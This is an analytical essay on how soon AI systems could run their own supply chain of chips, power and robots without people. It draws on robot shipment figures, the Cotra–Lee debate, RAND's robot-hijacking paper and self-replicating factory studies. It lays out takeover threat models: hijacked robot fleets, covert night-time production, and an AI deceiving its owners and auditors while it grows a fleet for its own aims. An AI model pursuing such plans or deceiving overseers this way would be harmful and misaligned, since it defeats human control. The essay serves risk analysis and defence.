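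Many of the humanoids do no productive work. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that research institutions had bought many of those sold in 2025, and that companies were using others to collect data for AI models. Carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants". Wang estimates that only about 10 per cent of the robots built that year were put to real-world use. According to Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026), these uses were mostly small trials, and there were few large, long-term installations.

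Humanoid robots may be shifting toward industrial and commercial use. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites the research firm SAG's finding that these uses accounted for more than 70 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier. But factories may still be testing some of the robots they have bought.

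A pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, gives a rough idea of how fast humanoid robots work. Robots from the American company Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours over 11 months, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*. That is about one part every 50 seconds, for an average of less than four hours a day. The numbers probably come from Figure, and they do not include how often people had to help. Figure has also said that the forearm, which packs many small components into a tight space, failed most often, a weakness the company had little reason to invent.

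Battery life also limits how long a humanoid can work. International Business Times gives about four hours for two other humanoids, Boston Dynamics' Atlas and 1X's NEO. According to All About Industries, humanoids are often still not reliable enough for industrial use. The International Federation of Robotics does not expect them to become universal factory helpers in the near or medium term, because ordinary industrial robots are better at fast, repetitive work that requires millimetre accuracy. The federation represents the makers of those ordinary robots, but the carmakers' pilots are small, which supports its view.

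### Robots that help to build robots

In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTech opened a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, to make humanoid and wheeled robots. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports the company's claim that "robots build robots" there. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* explains that humanoids do not assemble other humanoids from start to finish. Specialised automation, robot arms and human workers do most of the precision assembly, while UBTech's wheeled robots load and unload materials, sort components and carry them between stations.

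Those are some of the jobs an intruder would otherwise need people for, so the plant is a real advance, but it covers only part of the work. Each robot contains more than 2,000 screws, and the motors, gearboxes, bearings and batteries come from China's large network of suppliers. If an intruder seized the fleet in Liuzhou, the robots could carry gearboxes to the line only until the deliveries stopped.

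UBTech designed the plant to make more than 10,000 robots a year, at a rate of about one every ten minutes. Running around the clock at that rate, it would make more than 52,000 a year, so the annual figure presumably assumes something like one shift a day. Both numbers are design targets, and UBTech has yet to show that the plant can meet them.

In 2025 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced plans to use humanoid robots at its Houston plant, which makes AI servers for Nvidia. Servers matter more to an AI system than phones or cars do, but assembling them is only the last stage of production, and the chips inside come from factories that are much harder to run.

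### Hands or brains

Current humanoid robots could be of little use because their bodies are inadequate or because their software is. Cotra leans towards software as the explanation, as she does for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful without changes to their hardware, and a hostile AI system might already have a large robot workforce available to it. If the bodies are the problem, somebody would have to design and build better ones first.

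In his conversation with Cotra, Lee argues that human hands are hard for robots to match because they have many touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions. Dancing is difficult for people but fairly easy for a robot, while picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot because it requires exactly the right force. Lee also doubts that robots can match the body's energy efficiency, durability and low repair cost.

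Remotely operated robots are one way to separate the two explanations, because the body stays the same while a person supplies the intelligence. Students have built cheap robots that cook meals this way, which suggests that even simple hands can do a lot under good control. This favours Cotra's view, at least for household jobs. It is weaker evidence about fitting a bearing or connecting a cable inside a machine, where the operator often cannot see the part and has to feel for it.

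The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the data needed to learn such skills are missing. According to Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, he argues that AI systems learn from recorded examples, but nobody yet has sensors that can record the touch signals people rely on heavily when they handle things. A video of someone tightening a bolt shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or when the person feels the thread catch.

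The usual reply is that a robot need not copy human touch. Self-driving cars supplement their cameras with lidar and radar, which measure distance in ways the eye cannot, and a robot hand could likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared. Sensors are also improving, and International Business Times reports that the fingertips of Figure's latest model can detect a force of three grams. Such sensors would weaken Brooks's argument over time, but engineers would still have to collect many examples with the new fingers.

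Recent results in robot learning give Cotra some support. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot control model had improved by practising tasks and learning from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. A robot using the model made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The robot's arms ended in simple two-fingered grippers, so better software greatly improved what modest hardware could do.

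The company ran these tests itself, on tasks it had trained the model to do, and halving a high failure rate can still leave it too high for a factory. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, emphasizes reliability and long-term deployment as the field tries to move beyond narrow automation. According to the monograph, researchers have not yet agreed on the field's core challenges.

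Cotra asks whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, engineers know how to make one and lack only a reason to make it cheaply. Lee adds that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. However, people would have to make these changes before a takeover, because a robot that needs bigger knobs cannot use machines with small ones.

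Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. His caution comes partly from watching simpler robots. Six years before the conversation, he saw small robots delivering lunches along pavements, and they seemed to work well. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Once a humanoid prototype has all the necessary abilities, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or more affordable robots.

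Cotra says she would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robot learning stagnated. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. By his test, the nearly fourfold growth in shipments is evidence against his view, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because so many of the robots go to research, data collection and entertainment.

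### Time between repairs

Lee imagines a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days of use, whereas a human body can work for decades. Robots that have to maintain themselves spend a share R ÷ T of their working time on repairs, where R is the hours of robot labour each repair takes and T is the hours a robot works between breakdowns. If R equals T, the robots spend all their working time repairing one another.

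The table assumes that each repair takes 10 hours and that each robot works 7,000 hours a year, or about 19 hours a day.

| Hours of work between breakdowns | Share of working time spent on repairs | Breakdowns per robot per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 700 |
| 40 | 25% | 175 |
| 168 | 6% | 42 |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 3.5 |

A robot that fails after 168 hours, the length of a week, would be a poor purchase for a factory, but a fleet of such robots would still have 94 per cent of its time for work other than repairs. Spare parts are a harder problem than repair labour. If each breakdown uses up one part, a million of these robots would need 42 million parts a year, including elbow motors and gearboxes that somebody has to manufacture. Lee argues that an AI system needing only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that broke down every week.

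### A software update away

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper, warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile party with advanced AI, which could be a state, a criminal group or an AI system acting for itself. Most of these robots would not be humanoids, because the paper also counts self-driving cars, drones, and household and business robots. Security researchers have already demonstrated serious flaws in robots on sale. In September 2025 they made public a flaw that gave an intruder full control of several models from the Chinese company Unitree.

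A flaw in one popular model could affect a large part of the fleet. According to TechNode, AgiBot made 44 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and Unitree made about 31 per cent. An intruder who could command one company's robots might therefore command thousands at once.

RAND's table of possible effects has four levels: intimidation, violence, considerable damage and catastrophic damage. The examples range from stalking a family to general warfare, and none involves making anything. This is only weak evidence that hijacked robots could not build, because the paper's purpose was to describe threats. Elsewhere, Vermeer and colleagues do consider production, and suggest that governments could ban fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials.

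They also point out that widespread use of robots could slow recovery from an attack. If robots have taken over much of the repair work, too few trained people may be left to restore services. Staff with manual skills kept the Ukrainian blackouts short, so a utility that replaced its crews with robots would lose some of that protection.

The paper recommends favouring specialised designs and giving each robot only the features its job requires. A hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Possible limits include speed, grip strength and onboard computing power. A robot that cannot run a large AI model by itself is less useful to a hostile system. The paper also suggests allowing software updates only by cable at authorised charging stations. This would make it harder for outsiders to insert their own software but would not stop a malicious update from the manufacturer.

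This advice would keep each robot's range of tasks narrow, as the argument that remote control gives little power to build assumes. Market forces may help, since Lee expects specialised robots to remain cheaper for most tasks, with people doing the rest. But Cotra expects mining, power construction and maintenance to need general-purpose robots because the work varies so much. Vermeer and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it worth buying. A ban would also be hard to enforce, as companies could comply with its wording while defeating its purpose.

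### What hijacked robots could build

Suppose an intruder seized every humanoid robot shipped in 2025 and the first half of 2026, about 32,000 by the counts TechNode reports. Suppose also that they all still worked, had good hands and were as fast as people. The table shows how much labour they could supply before their owners regained control, counting 2,000 hours as a year's work for one person. The first row covers a single four-hour battery charge, and the others assume 20 hours of work a day, with time to recharge.

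| Time before owners regain control | Hours of robot labour | Equivalent years of one person's work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 128,000 | 64 |
| 1 day | 640,000 | 320 |
| 1 week | 4.5 million | 2,240 |
| 30 days | 19.2 million | 9,600 |

The robots are scattered among laboratories, shops, showrooms and trial production lines. If they were all in one place with the right materials, a month of this labour would be enough for a large building project. A plant with ten humanoids would give the intruder 1,400 hours of labour in a week, or about eight months of one person's work. In that time, good robots could run a stocked workshop, repair some machines and perhaps assemble a few more robots from parts in the storeroom. They could not make the chips for those robots, and the parts would soon run out.

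The owners would probably respond in less than a week. Staff would notice within minutes that a robot had left its station, and they could disconnect the network and switch off the chargers. A robot with enough computing power on board could keep working without a connection until its battery ran down. If the robots fought off the staff, they could keep the chargers on, but the police could cut off the site's electricity and stop deliveries. The robots would spend much of their time defending the building, and everyone would know where they were.

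A covert hijacking would allow more time. Robots that did their normal jobs by day could make something else at night, as long as nobody noticed the extra steel and electricity they used. A few useful parts might leave with the regular shipments. Those parts are probably the most that hijacked robots could build at present, and an AI system with money could order the same parts from a workshop at less risk.

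Whether general-purpose robots would close the gap depends on how many there are and what work they already do. If millions of them ran the mines, power stations and parts factories, an intruder who took control of them would control the supply chain as well as the labour. The owners might also be reluctant to switch the robots off, because too few skilled people would be left to run anything without them.

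### Robots that work with permission

An AI system that operated robots for their owners could reach that stage without hijacking anything. The owners would buy the robots, supply the power and parts, and pay for the system's mistakes while it learned. The robots would also collect the records of touch, failure and repair that Brooks thinks are missing. The system could spend years on this, whereas a hijacker would usually have only hours or days.

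The growth would all be public, since journalists would report the new factories, as they did in Liuzhou, and market researchers would count the robots. As in *AI 2027*, nobody would have a reason to object unless they knew the system was pursuing its own aims. The fleet would grow faster if the robots could do more of the work in their own supply chain.

Owners' permission also limits how much an AI system could automate, because owners pay for automation only while it saves them money. Lee points out that hiring someone to carry a box to a machine is often cheaper than using a robot that can walk. A fleet that grew for profit could therefore become enormous and still depend on people at thousands of sites. To become independent of them, an AI system would have to persuade its owners to automate the last few jobs at a loss. A careful auditor might ask why, but the system could answer that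 night-shift workers were hard to find, which would often be true.

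## How much of the supply chain an independent producer would need

Engineers ran into the problem of the last few jobs decades ago, while designing factories that could copy themselves on the Moon. They use the word "closure" for the share of a production system's parts and inputs that the system can make itself. A system with 100 per cent closure could keep building copies of itself from raw materials and sunlight, while one with any less would need a supplier or a stockpile.

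### Machines that copy themselves

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the physical version he imagined. The machine moves around in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, and throws it back if not. Once it has joined enough parts to make a second machine, it copies its tape into that machine and switches it on.

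Von Neumann proved that a machine can reproduce itself in an abstract model, so self-reproduction is logically possible. But the physical machine he described only assembles copies of itself from ready-made parts, which someone has to supply. The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer from the 2000s, prints many of the plastic parts for another RepRap but can't assemble them. The owner has to buy the motors, circuit boards and metal rods, and put everything together by hand.

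In the summer of 1980 a NASA team tried to close both gaps with a design for a lunar factory. A 100-tonne "seed" would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year. Robots would dig up soil, a chemical plant would extract the useful materials, other sections would make and assemble parts, and a roof of solar cells would supply power.

*1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter of the team's report, divides closure into matter, energy and information. The factory has to process materials in every way its own construction requires, generate enough power, and control all the work. It also has to make enough of every kind of part, fast enough. AI could help most with information. Matter is harder, because a machine added to fill one gap may contain parts the factory cannot make, and making those parts requires more machines.

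The team calculated that this process ends only if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part that the design did not yet include. If that average is m, a design that starts with N parts ends up with N ÷ (1 − m). A design that starts with 10,000 parts grows to 20,000 when m is 0.5 and to a million when m is 0.99.

The world economy already makes all its own machines, with people's help, so the list of what an independent producer would need is finite. The NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be. SpaceX has suggested that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need about a million people.

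### What a stockpile allows

Early studies of manufacturing in space, which the NASA team cited, put attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent for particular products. Engineers call the rest "vitamin parts" because the factory needs them in small amounts and cannot make them. They include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The weight of new machines that a stockpile can support is the stockpile's weight divided by the share of machine weight that the system cannot make. At 96 per cent closure by mass, each tonne of new machinery uses 40 kilograms of stockpiled parts, so 1,000 tonnes of parts support 25,000 tonnes of machines. The table also shows how long the parts last if the system starts with 100 tonnes of machinery and doubles every year.

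| Closure by mass | New machines from 1,000 tonnes of parts | Time until the parts run out |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 tonnes | 6.7 years |
| 96% | 25,000 tonnes | 8 years |
| 99% | 100,000 tonnes | 10 years |
| 99.9% | 1 million tonnes | 13.3 years |
| 100% | No limit from parts | Never |

Growth stops when the stockpiled parts run out, and the fleet then shrinks as its machines wear out. Raising closure from 96 to 99 per cent quadruples the fleet's peak size but adds only two years of growth, because a fleet that doubles every year takes two years to quadruple.

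A system could last longer if it stopped growing earlier. If it stopped at 5,000 tonnes with 96 per cent closure, it would have about 800 tonnes of parts left. If its machines lasted ten years, it would replace 500 tonnes of them a year and use 20 tonnes of parts, so the stockpile would last another 40 years. Partial closure could therefore keep a small system going for decades, provided the stockpile held the right mix of parts and they survived storage.

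Freitas and Zachary calculated that a fully closed seed could produce more than 4 billion tonnes a year after 18 years if all its machines helped build more machines, which they put at roughly the output of all human industry. At 96 per cent closure, the same output would need about 160 million tonnes of delivered parts every year, and a stockpile could not supply them for long.

Closure by mass also makes a system look more independent than it is. A 60-kilogram robot that lacks only its 20 grams of chips has 99.97 per cent closure but doesn't work. But such light parts are easy to stockpile. Forty lorries could carry 1,000 tonnes of chips, enough for 50 million robots. An AI system could buy control chips for its robots years ahead, though an order that large would be conspicuous. It would have more trouble stockpiling the processors it runs on, because every extra copy of itself needs more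 of them.

### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

The NASA team measured one cause of the difficulty, the rarity of some chemical elements. It calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. For a single element, this extraction ratio is:

R = O ÷ (E × I)

O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of the element that the chemical plant recovers, which the team assumed was 93 per cent. If a machine is 60 per cent iron and 1 per cent copper, the factory would have to process about 5 kilograms of soil from the Moon's dark plains to get enough iron for a kilogram of machine, because iron makes up 13.2 per cent of that soil. It would have to process about 750 kilograms to get enough copper, which makes up only 14.4 parts per million.

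The team did the full calculation for three mixes of elements.

| Mix of elements | Number of elements | Soil for each kilogram of product, at full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that US industry used | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average American use of non-fuel resources | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The team's own factory design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for more than 90 per cent closure. Closing the remaining gap took between ten and a thousand times as much. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent might well be cheaper. It reduced the problem in its own design, which needed far less soil because it used few elements and mostly common ones.

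Copper and other metals are easier to obtain on Earth than on the Moon, because geological processes have concentrated them into ores. But the ores are in different countries, so an independent producer would need mines and transport in many places.

Silicon is one of the most common elements, but the equipment that turns it into processors is hard to produce. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) calls nearly full closure, in which an industry makes almost everything it needs, "vastly easier" than full closure, because chip-making needs heavy, advanced machinery that would take up much of a young industry's resources. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) similarly finds that a space probe could in theory copy all its systems, but that the equipment for doing so is hard to make. It therefore proposes bringing some components from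 Earth, including the optics and lasers for the probe's 3D printers.

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) is more optimistic, claiming that a lunar system could reach full physical closure if its designers used common minerals, avoided exotic materials and added material from asteroids. This approach addresses the supply of elements better than the precision a chip plant needs, and nobody has built such a system.

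### A machine shop in a shed

The engineer Carl Feynman has proposed a self-reproducing machine for use on Earth, which he calls an Autofac. It is a metal shed about a metre on each side, weighs about 50 kilograms, and contains robot arms and small machine tools. An AI system in a distant data centre operates it. The owner feeds in about 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other supplies, and the Autofac builds a second one next to itself.

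Feynman estimates that the Autofac would take five weeks to copy itself. He starts from a machinist, who would need about a year to make all the tools in an ordinary machine shop. The Autofac's tools are a fifth of the normal size, which he expects to make the work five times as fast. Working without rest makes it another four times as fast, but the machine's clumsiness halves the speed. Together, these factors make the work ten times as fast, so it takes a tenth of a year.

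He estimates that the inputs are, by weight, 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, based partly on US consumption of each. The last 2 per cent is a one-kilogram "starter pack" that includes the electronics. He accepts that the smallest technological system that can physically reproduce itself is the entire economy, so the Autofac buys whatever it cannot make.

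Feynman imagines putting a self-replicating Autofac on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. It would have about a thousand descendants after a year and a billion after three. By then, the machines would also be building windmills and steel mills. The starter packs for a billion Autofacs would weigh a million tonnes, and people elsewhere would have to make the electronics in all of them. The machines would also need roughly 3 million tonnes of lubricant and cutting fluid. If the packs stopped arriving, the Autofacs could still make metal parts but not another Autofac.

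Engineers who discussed the proposal raised several objections. One had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. The company commonly ran production for six hours without people, but it still needed them for a list of jobs. Others pointed out that factories use plastics and hard carbide cutters because these are cheaper overall than steel, so a machine restricted to steel would be less efficient. That is a serious objection to a business plan, but it matters less for an AI system that values independence, as long as the machines still produce more than they use up.

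Another critic asked whether each generation would be less precise than the last. Feynman replied that between about 1750 and 1840 toolmakers worked out how to make precise tools with less precise ones, and that the Autofac, which is still a proposal, could use the same methods. This is a good answer for milled steel, though nobody has shown a robot doing the work unaided.

### A simpler way to make chips

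The person who proposed the scenario with scavenging robots and solar panels argued that a supply chain designed for simplicity instead of low cost could also make chips, for example with electron-beam lithography. The most advanced plants use extreme ultraviolet light to project a whole pattern onto a silicon wafer, which requires some of the most complicated machines in the world. An electron-beam machine draws the pattern with a fine beam. It is much easier to build and can draw finer details, but it is extremely slow, so the proposer imagined warehouses holding millions of these machines.

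By a rough estimate, an electron-beam machine would take about 40 days to draw one layer on a wafer. The drawing time is the electric charge needed per unit of area, multiplied by the area and divided by the beam's current. If the material needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the pattern covers 350 square centimetres (half of a standard wafer), and the current is 10 nanoamperes, one layer takes 3.5 million seconds. An extreme ultraviolet machine can print around 150 wafers an hour, so matching its output would take roughly 150,000 electron-beam machines.

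One machine would take almost seven years to finish a wafer of chips with 60 such layers. But a million machines would finish about 150,000 wafers a year, which at 60 large chips per wafer is 9 million chips before rejects. A thousand machines would make about 9,000 a year. The proposer's case is therefore stronger than one might expect, especially if the AI system needs only a modest supply.

But they cover only one part of chip-making. The plant would still have to purify silicon, grow crystals, deposit and etch thin layers, and keep everything almost perfectly clean. Each electron-beam machine also needs vacuum pumps, a steady high-voltage supply, a table that positions the wafer to within a few nanometres, and chips of its own. At one tonne and 10 kilowatts each, a million machines would weigh a million tonnes and use as much power as ten large nuclear reactors produce.

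Making older kinds of chip would be simpler still. The NASA team allowed only about 7 tonnes for its factory's chip-making equipment, which seemed reasonable in 1980 because chips were simple then. But older chips perform worse. Intel's 486 processor of 1989 had 1.2 million transistors, while Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, so it would take about 67,000 of the older chips to match the transistor count of one H100. They would also run more slowly and use far more electricity.

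The proposer is probably right that a minimal supply chain could be much simpler than the present one, since nobody has had a commercial reason to design a minimal one. How much simpler is unknown. An AI system would also need the first generation of equipment before it could make the second, and it would have to build or salvage it while its existing chips still worked.

### Knowledge that workers carry

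A producer with a complete set of machines would still need to know how to run them. Timothy B. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan each have specific knowledge, much of it tacit, such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine.

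Ajeya Cotra replied that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge before any such disaster, because automating the work is profitable. She also argued that more capable systems will be better at learning unfamiliar jobs. They could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Trial and error can be slow in a chip plant, because a wafer may take three months to pass through it. If some faults showed up only in the finished chip, 40 corrections made one after another would take ten years. Engineers shorten this by testing individual steps and trying several settings at once, and a more intelligent system would need fewer attempts. Lee's estimate of "decades" is plausible for people who start from textbooks, but it seems long for a system that has monitored the plant for years.

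Cotra and Lee disagree about whether companies have enough reason to give AI systems that experience. Lee suspects that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly for repairs, so replacing them would save wages without making the plant much faster. Cotra answers that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, is expanding more slowly than AI companies want. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but thinks the main obstacle to building them outside Taiwan may be that the Taiwanese experts' knowledge is hard to pass on. If he is right about that, companies have a strong reason to record the knowledge, which supports Cotra's forecast more than his.

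Other industries may be harder to learn from than chip-making. In another online discussion of self-sustaining factories, a participant with manufacturing experience said that chip plants are unusual because they collect gigabytes of data from every machine. Elsewhere, engineers often cannot tell whether a change helped unless something obviously breaks. An AI system might therefore find better records at TSMC than at the small companies that make its pumps and seals. Those companies also have less reason to automate, a difficulty Clara Collier raised with Cotra. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle the many small upstream jobs, since nobody would build a special machine for each one.

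### How fast robots could multiply

If robots could do all the jobs in their own supply chain, the remaining question would be how long they took to become numerous. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides the growth into three phases:

- **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems coach workers and reorganise companies. Forethought estimates that output might grow about tenfold, from workers who are twice as productive, companies that are three times as well run, and twice as many manual workers.
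- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines replace human labour. A single robot probably could not copy itself, but a network of factories together could.
- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build a wide range of structures, and can copy themselves faster because they are small.

For the start of the second phase, Forethought estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year. One of its two methods compares the value US manufacturers add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. The ratio is about one to two, so factories might take roughly two years to produce new equipment equal to their own value. Forethought shortens this to a year or less because it expects AI management to make the factories more productive.

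The second method is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises this estimate to between one and two years because the robots would also need new factories, then lowers it because AI would replace the human designers and managers.

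*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, gives a more cautious example. Factories that could copy themselves in two years, but used only three-quarters of their capacity to do so, would double about every two and a half years. The two papers use similar reasoning, so their agreement adds little confidence.

Growth from 10,000 robots to 10 million is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. The table shows how long that would take at different growth rates.

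| Time to double | Basis | Time from 10,000 to 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | A robot's earnings, before Forethought's corrections | About 4 years |
| 1 year | Forethought's main estimate | 10 years |
| 2 years | Factory figures, before its corrections | 20 years |
| 2.5 years | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 25 years |
| 6 years | The latest doubling of all the world's robots | 60 years |

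Growth could also speed up. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, as manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply. If the growth rate doubled after every three, and robot numbers at first took a year to double, the ten doublings would take about five and a half years. Forethought thinks robot numbers might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks under good conditions. These examples show that physics allows such speeds, but not that machines able to make chips and steel could reach them.

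Forethought calls its paper a rough research note, and its estimates are not entirely consistent. The main text gives "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years". The estimates also depend heavily on how much output goes into new machines. If half of the output had to cover other costs and a tenth of the machinery wore out each year, the US factory figures would imply a doubling time of about five years.

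A larger problem is that both methods count money, and so assume that everything is for sale. The $100,000 a robot earns can pay for another robot only if somebody makes the gearboxes and chips for it. If the robots made 96 per cent of each new 60-kilogram robot by weight and took the rest from the 1,000-tonne stockpile, they could build about 400,000 more. Starting from 10,000 robots, they would run out of parts after a little over five doublings, about half the number needed to reach 10 million. The real total would be lower, because the factories would also need parts from the stockpile. Once the stocks run out, the whole system can grow no faster than its slowest essential supplier, and Forethought acknowledges that one type of equipment could hold back the rest.

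### When AI systems could do without people

Self-sufficient AI, as Cotra defines it in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, would have to produce all its own chips, power and robots, and run all the industry behind them, so that it could keep copying itself indefinitely without people. It would also have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran out, which would require original science as well as maintenance.

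The definition covers what companies have installed as well as what AI could do. An AI system might be capable of running power stations but unable to take over in time if the people still running them died. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She expects companies to automate physical and intellectual work at the same time, and AI systems to become much more intelligent. She also thinks it could be achieved with tiny biological machines instead of robots. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

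Lee's main economic argument is that companies will automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and keep hiring a person for the rest. Experience with closure supports him, since engineers who wanted a self-copying factory also found it cheaper to buy in the last few per cent. Cotra's best answer is that general-purpose robots could make it worthwhile to automate each of the leftover tasks, because one machine could learn many of them.

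Lee seems to have the stronger case about what ordinary business would produce by itself, because a company wants cheap output and gains nothing from being able to survive the death of its customers. His case is weaker if AI systems become much better at designing equipment and learning trades, which would make the last few per cent cheaper. Lee bases his forecast on his reporting about robots and self-driving cars, and Cotra bases hers on her expectations about AI progress; neither uses a model of the supply chain.

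In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) listed 21 technologies that AI systems would need to survive in the physical world, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and self-replication. He concluded that becoming fully independent without human support would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology, and that human help could shorten this considerably.

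The method is too weak to support the number. Yamakawa drew up the list with help from ChatGPT, then had language models rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a problem that may take over a century. In four rounds of ratings, the models rated the work as harder with less human help. In a fifth, Google's Gemini rated it as easier with less human help, and rated most of the technologies as achievable within a few decades by AI systems alone in space. Yamakawa himself warns against placing much trust in the predictions. The list is still a useful reminder of how much a self-sufficient system would need besides chips and robots.

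### Counting what people still do

Cotra wants a map of the tasks in the AI supply chain that people still do, which would narrow the disagreement. It would show, for example, how automated TSMC and the electricity industry are. She expects robots to take over more of these tasks in the next few years. If they didn't, she would conclude that progress was slower than she thought. Lee would look especially at whether general-purpose robots were taking over the last 1 per cent.

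Neither of them mentioned an existing map when they spoke in 2026, and Cotra described making one as a project someone could do. Governments publish some of the data it would need. Input–output tables show what each industry buys from the others, and employment surveys count workers in each occupation. But neither source shows which of a plant's tasks would stop production if nobody did them, so a researcher would have to visit plants or obtain their maintenance records.

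A count of workers alone could mislead, because a plant with 1,000 employees might run for a month without them, while a plant with ten might stop overnight. For each stage, a useful map would include:

- the tasks that people still do, and how often
- how long the stage could run without anyone on site
- how many other plants could replace it
- which spare parts and materials it needs, and how many days' supply it holds
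- whether people do each remaining task because machines cannot, or because people are cheaper

The last item is most relevant to the dispute between Cotra and Lee. Cheaper robots could take over the remaining tasks within a few years if cost is the main obstacle, but if machines cannot yet do those tasks, automating them will require new inventions, and nobody can predict when those will come.

Companies may be reluctant to supply this information because it would also show an attacker which stages are easiest to stop. A government could collect it in confidence and publish only summary figures, such as the share of stages that could run for a week, a month or a year without people.
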